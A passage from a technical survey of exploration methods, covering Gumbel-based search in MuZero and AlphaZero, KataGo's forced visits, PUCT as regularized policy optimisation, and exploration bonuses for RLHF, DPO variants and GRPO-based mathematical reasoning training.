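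*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves in which searching does worse than not searching. The moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing a move at random according to the priors scores 0.2 on average. A program with two simulations that examines the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one scores 0. PUCT examines the same two moves if it starts with the one with the highest prior, and the training target becomes 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With four simulations PUCT would reach the good move, so the failure depends on having few simulations for the number of moves.

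Their remedy is to choose the moves to examine at random, without repeats:

1. The program draws a random number $g(a)$ for each move from a *Gumbel distribution*, a skewed bell curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior.
2. It examines the moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing moves according to their priors without replacement.
3. It plays the examined move with the highest value of $g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(q(a))$, where $q$ is the value found and $\sigma$ is any increasing function.

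Without the last term, the third step would choose a move at random with the priors as probabilities. Adding the term can only change that choice to a move of higher value, so if the values are correct, the program does at least as well on average as the network alone. In the example, the two examined moves include the good one 49 per cent of the time, so with enough weight on the values, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

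For larger searches, Sequential Halving replaces PUCT at the position where the search starts. With 200 simulations, the program samples 16 moves, divides about 50 visits equally among them, and drops the worse half. It then repeats this with the remaining 8, 4 and 2 moves. This suits the task better than a rule designed to limit regret, because only the move finally played affects the game. The training target also changes to give unvisited moves an estimate of the position's average value, so the network doesn't learn to avoid a move merely because the search skipped it.

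They tested the method on MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, and on AlphaZero itself for chess.

| Game | Simulations per move in training | Original search | With Gumbel sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 board | 16 or fewer | Fails to learn | Learns reliably, even with 2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4 or fewer | Fails to learn | Learns reliably, even with 2 |
| Go, 19×19 board | 400 | Learns very well | As good or better |
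| Chess | 400 | Learns very well | About as good |

The small-board result comes from only two runs per setting, but the settings differed in whether the program learned at all. At 400 simulations, PUCT had few problems left to fix.

### Noise and forced visits

AlphaZero's own remedy is random noise in the priors at the starting position. KataGo does the same, replacing each prior with

$$0.75\,P(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a),$$

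where the values of $\eta$ are random and add up to 1 over all moves. If move C in the first example drew 0.2, its prior would rise from 0.001 to about 0.051. Even with unvisited moves counted as losses, its first visit would come at about visit 150 instead of 304,000.

Danihelka and colleagues note that adding the noise makes the policy worse when the network's priors are already right. The noise also does not help the search find neglected moves deeper in the tree, such as an opponent's surprising reply.

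Wu noticed another weakness. A good move that noise brought into the search could get a poor first result and then no further visits. KataGo therefore forces each visited move at the starting position to have at least

$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

visits, where $N$ is the total so far and $P$ includes the noise. After 800 visits, a move with a prior of 0.051 would have at least nine. The forced share falls as the search continues.

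Most of the moves that noise promotes are bad, and a network trained on the raw visit counts would learn to predict them. KataGo corrects the counts before training. It subtracts up to $n_{\text{forced}}$ visits from every move except the most visited one, stopping if the subtraction would raise a move's PUCT score to the most visited move's. It then drops any move left with a single visit. A forced move that turned out well keeps its visits. KataGo thus explores with one set of visits and trains on another, much as Optimistic Actor-Critic separates its exploration policy from its target policy.

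When Wu removed forced visits and the correction together, KataGo needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. The test covered only roughly the first two days of training, and Wu suspects that the benefit would have kept growing. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that the two techniques also sped up learning in a separate program, though it calls the evidence "not definitive". The more recent *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* proposes starting additional lines of play from uncertain positions, using moves that the search ranked second.

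### Search as a compromise with the network

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, explain what PUCT computes. They prove that the shares of visits approximate the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P,\pi), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

The first part is the expected result. The second is a penalty for differing from the network's priors, measured by KL divergence, and $|A|$ is the number of moves. The penalty weakens roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a short search stays close to the network and a long one relies on the results it finds. The exact solution is

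$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the three moves in the first example, it gives 78.7 per cent for A, 21.3 per cent for B and 0.015 per cent for C. The search had given A and B 79 and 21 of its 100 visits. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution as the one that makes every move's score equal.

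This explains why the formula can work well without being a confidence bound. The formula improves on the network cautiously, like several successful methods that limit how far each update can change a policy. This also explains the trouble with short searches. If the values stay fixed, the visit shares can differ from the exact solution by up to $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, which is 0.02 for three moves and 100 visits, but 0.31 for 362 moves and 800 visits.

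Grill and colleagues modified MuZero to use the exact solution for searching, playing and training. On Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified version did much better than the original with 5 simulations and only slightly better with 50. Most of the gain with 5 simulations came from the training target, while most of the gain with 50 came from sampling moves from the exact solution during the search, where positions deeper in the tree still get few visits.

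Random draws are unlikely to make the search visit a move to which the network gives a very low probability. If unvisited moves still counted as losses, C would have about an 8 per cent chance of a visit in 800 simulations, far less than noise can provide.

Weichart uses the same theory to restore some uncertainty to the formula. He multiplies the main part of the bonus by the standard deviation of the move's results, so moves with variable results get more visits. In tests on small Atari-like games, with 64 simulations per move, his version beat PUCT on two games with random events and did about as well on the others. But the prior still multiplies the whole bonus, so a move with a prior of 0.001 has the same disadvantage as before.

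### Which program or line of reasoning to extend

Researchers now use the same kind of score to direct language models. The system in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) keeps every program it has written in a tree and scores each one by its rank on the task plus a PUCT term. The language model writes a modified version of the highest-scoring program. The system then runs the new program and adds one to the visit count of each of its ancestors. Unlike AlphaZero, which chooses one move after another down the tree, the system compares all the programs at once, so it can return directly to an old one.

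*Branch2Skill* (2026) applies PUCT to steps of reasoning. A language model writes several possible next steps and rates the progress of each. When the model's probabilities are unavailable, all the steps written together get equal priors, which removes the bias against unlikely ones. But the search still can't examine a step that the model never wrote. Noise and forced visits don't solve this problem as they do for neglected moves in Go, where the rules list every legal move.

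In some tests, PUCT beats simpler selection rules. *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (2025) compares it with random selection in a search for distinct high-reward solutions. PUCT visited 4,816 states to find four solutions, while random selection visited 5,734. To find sixteen, PUCT visited 20,816 states and random selection visited 30,754.

*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) tests four rules in a search for the best machine-learning method and settings for a dataset. Over ten datasets, PUCT had an average rank of 1.65, Thompson sampling 2.50, UCT 2.90 and epsilon-greedy 2.95. UCT's low rank suggests that the prior helped more than the optimism did. Informative priors also helped in Weichart's tests on artificial trees, which didn't involve language models. A form of Thompson sampling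 did well on small trees in those tests but fell behind on larger ones, possibly because it assumed a fixed amount of uncertainty.

A much larger study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), found that no method was reliably best. It compared 30 ways of running such a search on three mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a small space. The comparison used more than 3.1 million outputs from four language models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The greedy baseline always modified the best program so far. Adding UCT or PUCT produced large gains for some combinations of model and problem but not for others.

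The best overall result came from an epsilon-greedy rule that extended a random earlier program 20 per cent of the time. Its advantage over the greedy baseline was significant before correction for the number of methods tested ($p = 0.023$) but not after ($p = 0.68$). Each method had only five runs per combination, so the study could have missed modest benefits, but it does show that success on one problem is weak evidence for using PUCT on another.

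Gupta and colleagues got better results by postponing the choice of search method. They started 12 runs with various methods and kept the best five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. This took the same total computation as five full runs and averaged 85.75 per cent, compared with 84.35 for the greedy baseline and 84.54 for five different methods run to the end. As in Sequential Halving, they tried every candidate equally before dropping any.

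## Language models: a bonus for familiar answers and a bonus for rare ones

PUCT can guide a trained language model without changing it. Exploration also matters during training, because the model learns from answers it writes.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, so it is a policy. The prompt is the starting state, and a whole answer can be treated as one action. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token answers. No program can score them all and take the highest, and nearly all of them would have a count of zero.

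Researchers therefore apply the bonus during training, so that answers worth trying become more likely when the model later samples tokens as usual.

### Learning from preferences

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. (In many experiments another model does the comparing.) A *reward model* turns these choices into scores. It assumes that only the difference between two rewards matters:

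$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95 per cent.

The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to the *reference model*, the model from which training starts. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

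Here $\beta$ weights the penalty, whereas in the optimistic rule it weighted the bonus. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a familiar answer 90 per cent of the time and a rare one 10 per cent, and the rare one's reward is 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the rare answer 45 per cent of the time.

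*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) inverts this formula to express an answer's reward, up to a constant, as $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. It can then train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the online version, the model samples new pairs of answers each round, exploring only through the randomness of that sampling, and trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

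*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows how severe this problem can be, using an example with only two answers in which the reference model gives the better one a very low probability. When $\beta$ is small, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best possible score for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

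### Three bonuses from 2024

In May 2024 three groups proposed similar remedies: XPO, which is the method of Xie and colleagues, SELM (self-exploring language models) and VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe what the three have in common. Each round, the learner picks the reward model with the highest value of

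$$\text{fit to the comparisons} + \alpha\,\max_{\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

The second part is the best score any policy could reach if the reward model were right. Among reward models that fit the data about equally well, the learner favors the one whose best policy scores highest, which applies optimism to the whole problem at once.

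In practice XPO adds one term to the DPO loss. Training minimises

$$\text{DPO loss} + \alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are answers that the reference model wrote in earlier rounds. The extra term lowers the probability of the reference model's own answers. Probabilities add up to 1, so other answers gain.

### Why the bonus can cancel out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the shared formula, taken literally, has no effect. The proof is short:

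1. The formula for the best policy also gives the best score, which is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$. This is the bonus.
2. As in DPO, replace the reward with $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The bonus becomes $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$.
3. Averaging over the reference model's answers multiplies each ratio by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which leaves the sum of $\pi(y)$ over all answers. That sum is 1, so the bonus is $\beta\log 1 = 0$ for every policy.

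What remains is the ordinary DPO loss.

The constant that step 2 drops explains why the optimism disappears. Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 points to every answer's reward doesn't change how well the reward model fits the comparisons. The addition raises the best score by 5 points but leaves the policy the same. The table shows this for the familiar and the rare answer, with $\beta = 1$.

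| Reward of familiar answer | Reward of rare answer | Trained probability of rare answer | Best score | Best score minus the reference model's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 7 | 45% | 5.49 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 3 | 69% | 1.07 | 0.77 |

The learner can move from the first row to the second and raise the best score by any amount without becoming more likely to try the rare answer.

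Some researchers replace the KL penalty with other measures of distance. Li and colleagues study a family of them with a parameter $q$ between 0 and 1, where $q = 1$ is the usual KL penalty and $q = \tfrac12$ corresponds to the Hellinger distance. The bonus then pushes up each answer's probability with a force proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-q}.$$

At $q = 1$ the push is the same for every answer, so it changes nothing. Suppose instead that $q = \tfrac12$ and the model currently gives each of two answers 10 per cent of the time. If the reference model gave them 40 and 2.5 per cent of the time, the pushes are 2 and 0.5. The familiar answer gets four times the push of the rare one, whereas optimism requires a larger push for the rare one. Taken alone, the bonus is highest when the trained model is identical to the reference model. It therefore pulls the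 learner back towards the reference model, whereas the ensemble bonus in the Atari case only risked being too flat to help.

Li and colleagues extend that last claim to a wider class of penalties, but their proof of the extension has a gap because it doesn't check that the point where the bonus has zero slope is a maximum. For the Pearson chi-squared divergence, one of the penalties they list, the bonus equals the divergence itself, so it is lowest when the two models agree and increases the difference between them.

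### Which methods the proof covers

SELM and VPO both start from the shared formula, but neither trains on it in that form. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's answers, as in the last column of the table. Adding 5 points to everything then gains nothing, while raising the rare answer's reward still does. After the substitution in step 2, the original bonus is still zero, and the subtracted part leaves

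$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi(y)]$$

plus a constant. This is the same kind of term as XPO's. VPO instead fixes the constant by requiring rewards to average zero over a chosen set of answers. Its program uses rejected answers for this set, which don't meet the requirement, so the theory doesn't quite describe the program.

The proof therefore covers a formula that none of the three methods uses unchanged. Li and colleagues accept that the methods can work in practice, and they object to XPO only because its derivation depends on the KL penalty. They also write that earlier bonuses favour familiar answers under that penalty, but their proof shows only that the bonus has no effect there.

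Nor does the proof contradict XPO's guarantee, which applies to the loss with the extra term. After $T$ rounds, the best model so far falls short of the best possible one by at most about

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms, including that of the number of candidate models. $R$ is the range of the rewards, and $V$ limits how far any candidate's log-probabilities can be from the reference model's. $C$ measures how much the candidates differ in the answers they favour. It can be small even if the reference model almost never gives the best answer. In the two-answer example it is at most 2, so XPO avoids the exponential wait.

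The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a loss that may have many local minima. The factor $e^{2R}$ is also large, about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, over three rounds. The model scored 29.4 with XPO and 27.3 with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, and 27.2 against 24.9 on Arena-Hard, a similar test. They caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 or 4 points, so gains of about 2 points are weak evidence that XPO is better.

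### A corrected bonus

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is to make the bonus depend on the reference model in a way that offsets the pull of the penalty. For the usual penalty, one version is simply

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\pi(y)].$$

This bonus has slope $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ with respect to $\pi(y)$, so it most strongly discourages the answers that the reference model gives most often. In the two-answer example, the slope is −0.9 for the familiar answer and −0.1 for the rare one, so probability moves to the rare one. Other versions use $1/\pi(y)$ or $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi(y))$, and the logarithm in XPO and SELM is another special case. The bonus applies only to answers that lost their comparisons, to avoid lowering the probability of those that won.

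The bonus for rare answers uses an answer's rarity under the reference model as a stand-in for uncertainty. Unlike a bonus based on counts, it doesn't shrink with repeated trials, so an answer that the reference model rarely produces gets the same bonus after a thousand trials as before the first.

The next table gives win rates against the untrained model under the usual penalty, after three rounds of training.

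| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Corrected bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The gains over DPO are 1 to 3 points, no larger than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues found on other chat tests. The wording of the answers became only slightly more varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2 per cent with DPO and between 84.2 and 84.5 per cent with the bonus. However, the answers shifted towards ones that the reference model gives lower probability.

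The researchers could also test the uncorrected formula with the other penalties. Under the Hellinger penalty, it lowered the win rate from 72.7 to 71.5 per cent for Mistral and from 71.1 to 68.2 per cent for Llama. Under a third penalty, it lowered Mistral's win rate from 51.1 to 47.5 per cent but slightly raised Llama's. Three of the four results agree with the theory.

The gains were clearer in mathematics. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 problems and removed those that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, then measured the share of test problems the model solved within 16 attempts. The corrected bonus raised this share from 57.8 per cent to about 65 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and from 89.8 to about 93 on the easier MATH-500. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition, the share rose from 23.2 per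 cent to between 28.2 and 29.5, but the test has only 30 problems, so this is fewer than two extra solutions. Rarity under the reference model is a good guide here because the researchers had removed most problems whose right answer was common.

### Comparisons that reveal little

XPO compares each new answer with one from the reference model. Chen and colleagues argue that such comparisons become uninformative once the model has improved. Suppose two new answers are 5 and 6 points better than the reference model's answer. They win 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of their comparisons with the reference answer, so a learner would need thousands of these comparisons to tell which is better. If the two new answers are compared directly, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time. The factor $e^{2R}$ in the guarantee comes from the uninformative comparisons with the reference model.

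Their method, SE-POPO, periodically replaces the opponent with a recent version of the model being trained. It gives a bonus for a high estimated chance of beating this opponent, not for a high estimated reward. They prove that, if preferences depend linearly on known features, the number of comparisons it needs still grows steeply, but with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially.

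On AlpacaEval 2, SE-POPO scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and DPO 36.1. On prompts like those in training, the three were within a point of each other. Models trained with the two exploring methods, SE-POPO and XPO, also wrote answers about 4 per cent longer than those from DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, because a model can lower the probability of existing answers by writing longer ones.

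### When the penalty does the exploring

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a learner may not need a bonus. The learner estimates the rewards, puts them into the formula for the best policy without adding an uncertainty term, and draws its answers from the resulting policy. Regret, measured with the penalty included, grows at most in proportion to $\log T$. Earlier proofs of that rate relied on optimism. In experiments, the method did about as well as more elaborate ones.

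The greedy learner with two slot machines could drop the better one after a single failure, but the penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula never reduces an answer's probability below $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its original value. With $\beta = 1$ that is 37 per cent, so the learner keeps trying every answer that the reference model gives reasonably often.

With $\beta = 0.01$, the floor is $e^{-100}$ times the original, too low to offer any protection. Xie and colleagues found that online DPO fails in this kind of case. The two results are compatible because a logarithmic limit can include a constant that is enormous when $\beta$ is small. A bonus therefore matters most when the designer wants the model to move far from where it started.

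### How training narrows the answers

In mathematics, a program can check each final answer, so nobody has to compare answers or fit a reward model. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. GRPO, a common training method, has the model write a group of solutions to each question, then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every solution in the group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them.

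Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base to compare GRPO with an untrained model that had the same number of attempts at the same questions. The model being trained with GRPO solved new questions faster at first, but then slowed and ended up solving fewer in total than the untrained model.

During training, the model also gave fewer different answers than the untrained model did, even to questions it had never solved. A question with only wrong answers gives the model no reward to learn from, so if questions were independent, the model would keep answering it as before. Song and colleagues conclude that as the model learns to concentrate on one answer to questions it has solved, it also varies its answers to the others less, which makes it less likely to find a correct one by chance. Language models already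 tend to commit early when they choose between options, and this training has a similar effect on their answers.

### Counting final answers

A program can't usefully count whole solutions, since hardly any two are identical. Final answers are much easier to count. Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 different ones per question on average, even after many attempts. They therefore gave each solution a bonus based on its final answer:

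$$b(x,a) = \min\left(1,\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right),$$

where $N(x,a)$ is how often the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ during training. They multiplied the bonus by 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen before adding it to the training signal. They also kept the bonus from directly changing how the model writes the final answer. Otherwise the model could have collected it by attaching an odd number to its usual reasoning.

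The bonus consistently helped the model solve more training questions. On test questions it didn't help reliably.

The form of the bonus may explain this. UCB1's bonus accounts for noisy rewards, but checking a mathematical answer gives the same result every time, so one check is enough to show that 12 is wrong. Yet the bonus for answering 12 is still 0.1 after 100 visits. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to answers already known to be wrong harms what the model learns about new questions.

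Their remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the bonus changes sign at four visits, because $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$:

| Visits to the answer | Original bonus | Bonus minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The model now receives a positive bonus for a new answer and a negative one for an answer it has given many times. If every solution in the group is right, the researchers set the bonus to zero, so the model isn't penalized for repeating a correct answer. On easier questions they used a baseline of 1, which makes the bonus purely a penalty for repetition.

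The reason the baseline works is less clear. Song and colleagues note that subtracting the same constant from every solution doesn't change the average direction of training. The benefit may come from chance differences between small groups. It may also come from the exception for all-correct groups, which don't receive the deduction that every mixed group does.

They trained on either 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset (easy) or 3,840 from the DAPO dataset (medium), and tested on MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems. The table gives two scores for each method at the end of training, averaged over three runs. *Pass@1* is the percentage of questions a model solves in one attempt, and *pass@32* is the percentage it solves at least once in 32 attempts.

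| Method | Llama, easy | Llama, medium | Qwen, easy | Qwen, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Original bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Minus the average bonus in the group | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| Minus a constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
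| Penalty for repeats within the group | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The original bonus helped Llama but lowered Qwen's pass@1 on both datasets. Subtracting a constant raised pass@1 in all four cases, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The Llama results varied more between runs, so the smaller gains there are uncertain.

Part of the benefit came from a smaller decline late in training. On the medium questions, Llama's pass@32 without a bonus was 47.4 at its best and 36.2 at the end. With the constant baseline it was 44.8 at its best and 39.3 at the end. If each run had been stopped at its peak, pass@32 would have been higher without the bonus.

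The researchers also collected questions that the untrained model had failed 512 times in a row, 996 of them for Llama. The model solved more of these with the bonuses than with GRPO, and the margin was wider than on the other datasets. But no method trained on these questions did meaningfully better on the tests.

Counting final answers works only if the model generalizes. Song and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with $K$ possible solutions and $m$ final answers. If learning about one solution reveals nothing about others with the same answer, a learner may have to try a large share of the $K$ solutions before finding a good one. But if seeing an answer once reveals all the solutions that lead to it, a UCB rule over answers keeps regret to about $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, as if there were only $m$ options.

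### Variety within one group

A bonus based on past counts doesn't guarantee variety among solutions written at the same time. If one answer has the lowest count, the model gets the largest total bonus by giving that answer in all eight solutions, just as the navigation service sent every driver down the same road.

The last method in the table avoids this by ignoring the past. It penalises each solution by the number of others in the group with the same final answer, divided by the group size. If three of eight solutions end in 12, each of the three loses 2/8. On unsolved questions, the method produced 5.4 different answers per group of eight, compared with 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for past counts with a constant baseline. It also had the highest pass@32 in three of the four columns. But it has the opposite weakness, since a model could avoid the penalty by giving the same set of eight different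 wrong answers every time.

### Novelty without a final answer to count

Proofs and computer programs have no short final answer to count. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists 14 earlier attempts to encourage exploration in this kind of training. These attempts measure novelty in ways ranging from the randomness of individual tokens to the prediction errors of random network distillation.

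Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the language model's internal activity. While a model reads a solution, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. They average these lists and compress the result to 512 numbers, $h$. The bonus is

$$h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the solutions used for comparison and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Linear bandit methods use the same quantity to measure uncertainty. Suppose each description has only two numbers, $\lambda$ is 1, and nine solutions have the description $(1,0)$. Another solution like them gets $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, and one described by $(0,1)$ gets 1. The formula therefore acts like a count that also recognises partial similarity. In training, the sum covers only the current group, so this bonus also ignores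 the past.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. Compared with the untrained model, GRPO raised the share of problems solved in a few attempts but lowered the share solved in many. With the bonus, the share solved in many attempts stayed the same or rose, at a small loss for few attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the model with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256.

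The measure's usefulness depends on the quality of the model behind it. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used it to choose the most varied solutions from a large pool. This helped strong models find a right answer with fewer checks, but the weakest models did no better or got worse. It also failed when they raised the temperature, probably because the measure rates incoherent text as novel.

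In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a larger language model to sort each group of solutions by their main idea. They then divide each solution's training signal by $f^{a}$, where $f$ is the number of solutions in the group that share its idea and $a$ is between 0 and 1. If four correct solutions to $x^2-5x+6=0$ use the quadratic formula and one uses factorisation, then with $a = 1$ each of the four counts a quarter as much as the fifth.

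The same division applies to wrong solutions, so a unique failed attempt gets the full penalty and each of four similar failures gets a quarter of it. The method therefore favours a rare idea only after it has succeeded, while an optimistic rule would favour it before the first trial. The method still helped on most tests. Averaged over all numbers of attempts up to 256, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved 33.5 per cent of AIME problems, against 27.3 per cent after ordinary training and 30.2 per cent before any training. On harder mathematics questions, the model trained this way only matched the untrained one.

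*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a diversity bonus to correct solutions and restarts the model from promising partial ones. Compared with GRPO, the two changes together raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by about 5 points with one attempt and 7 points with sixteen.

### Keeping the bonus out of the final model

A novelty bonus can damage abilities that the training doesn't test. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding one directly to the reward made a model's answers more varied but lowered its scores on general knowledge.

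The proposed remedy uses two models. An *explorer* trains with the bonus and looks for unfamiliar solutions. A filter removes its failed attempts, and a *student* learns from the rest without receiving the bonus. The designer can make the explorer's bonus large without directly distorting what the student optimises. Optimistic Actor-Critic and DEVOTE separate the two roles in a similar way for robots. The student's training data is off-policy, because the explorer generated it, and the filter can check only whether the final answers are right.
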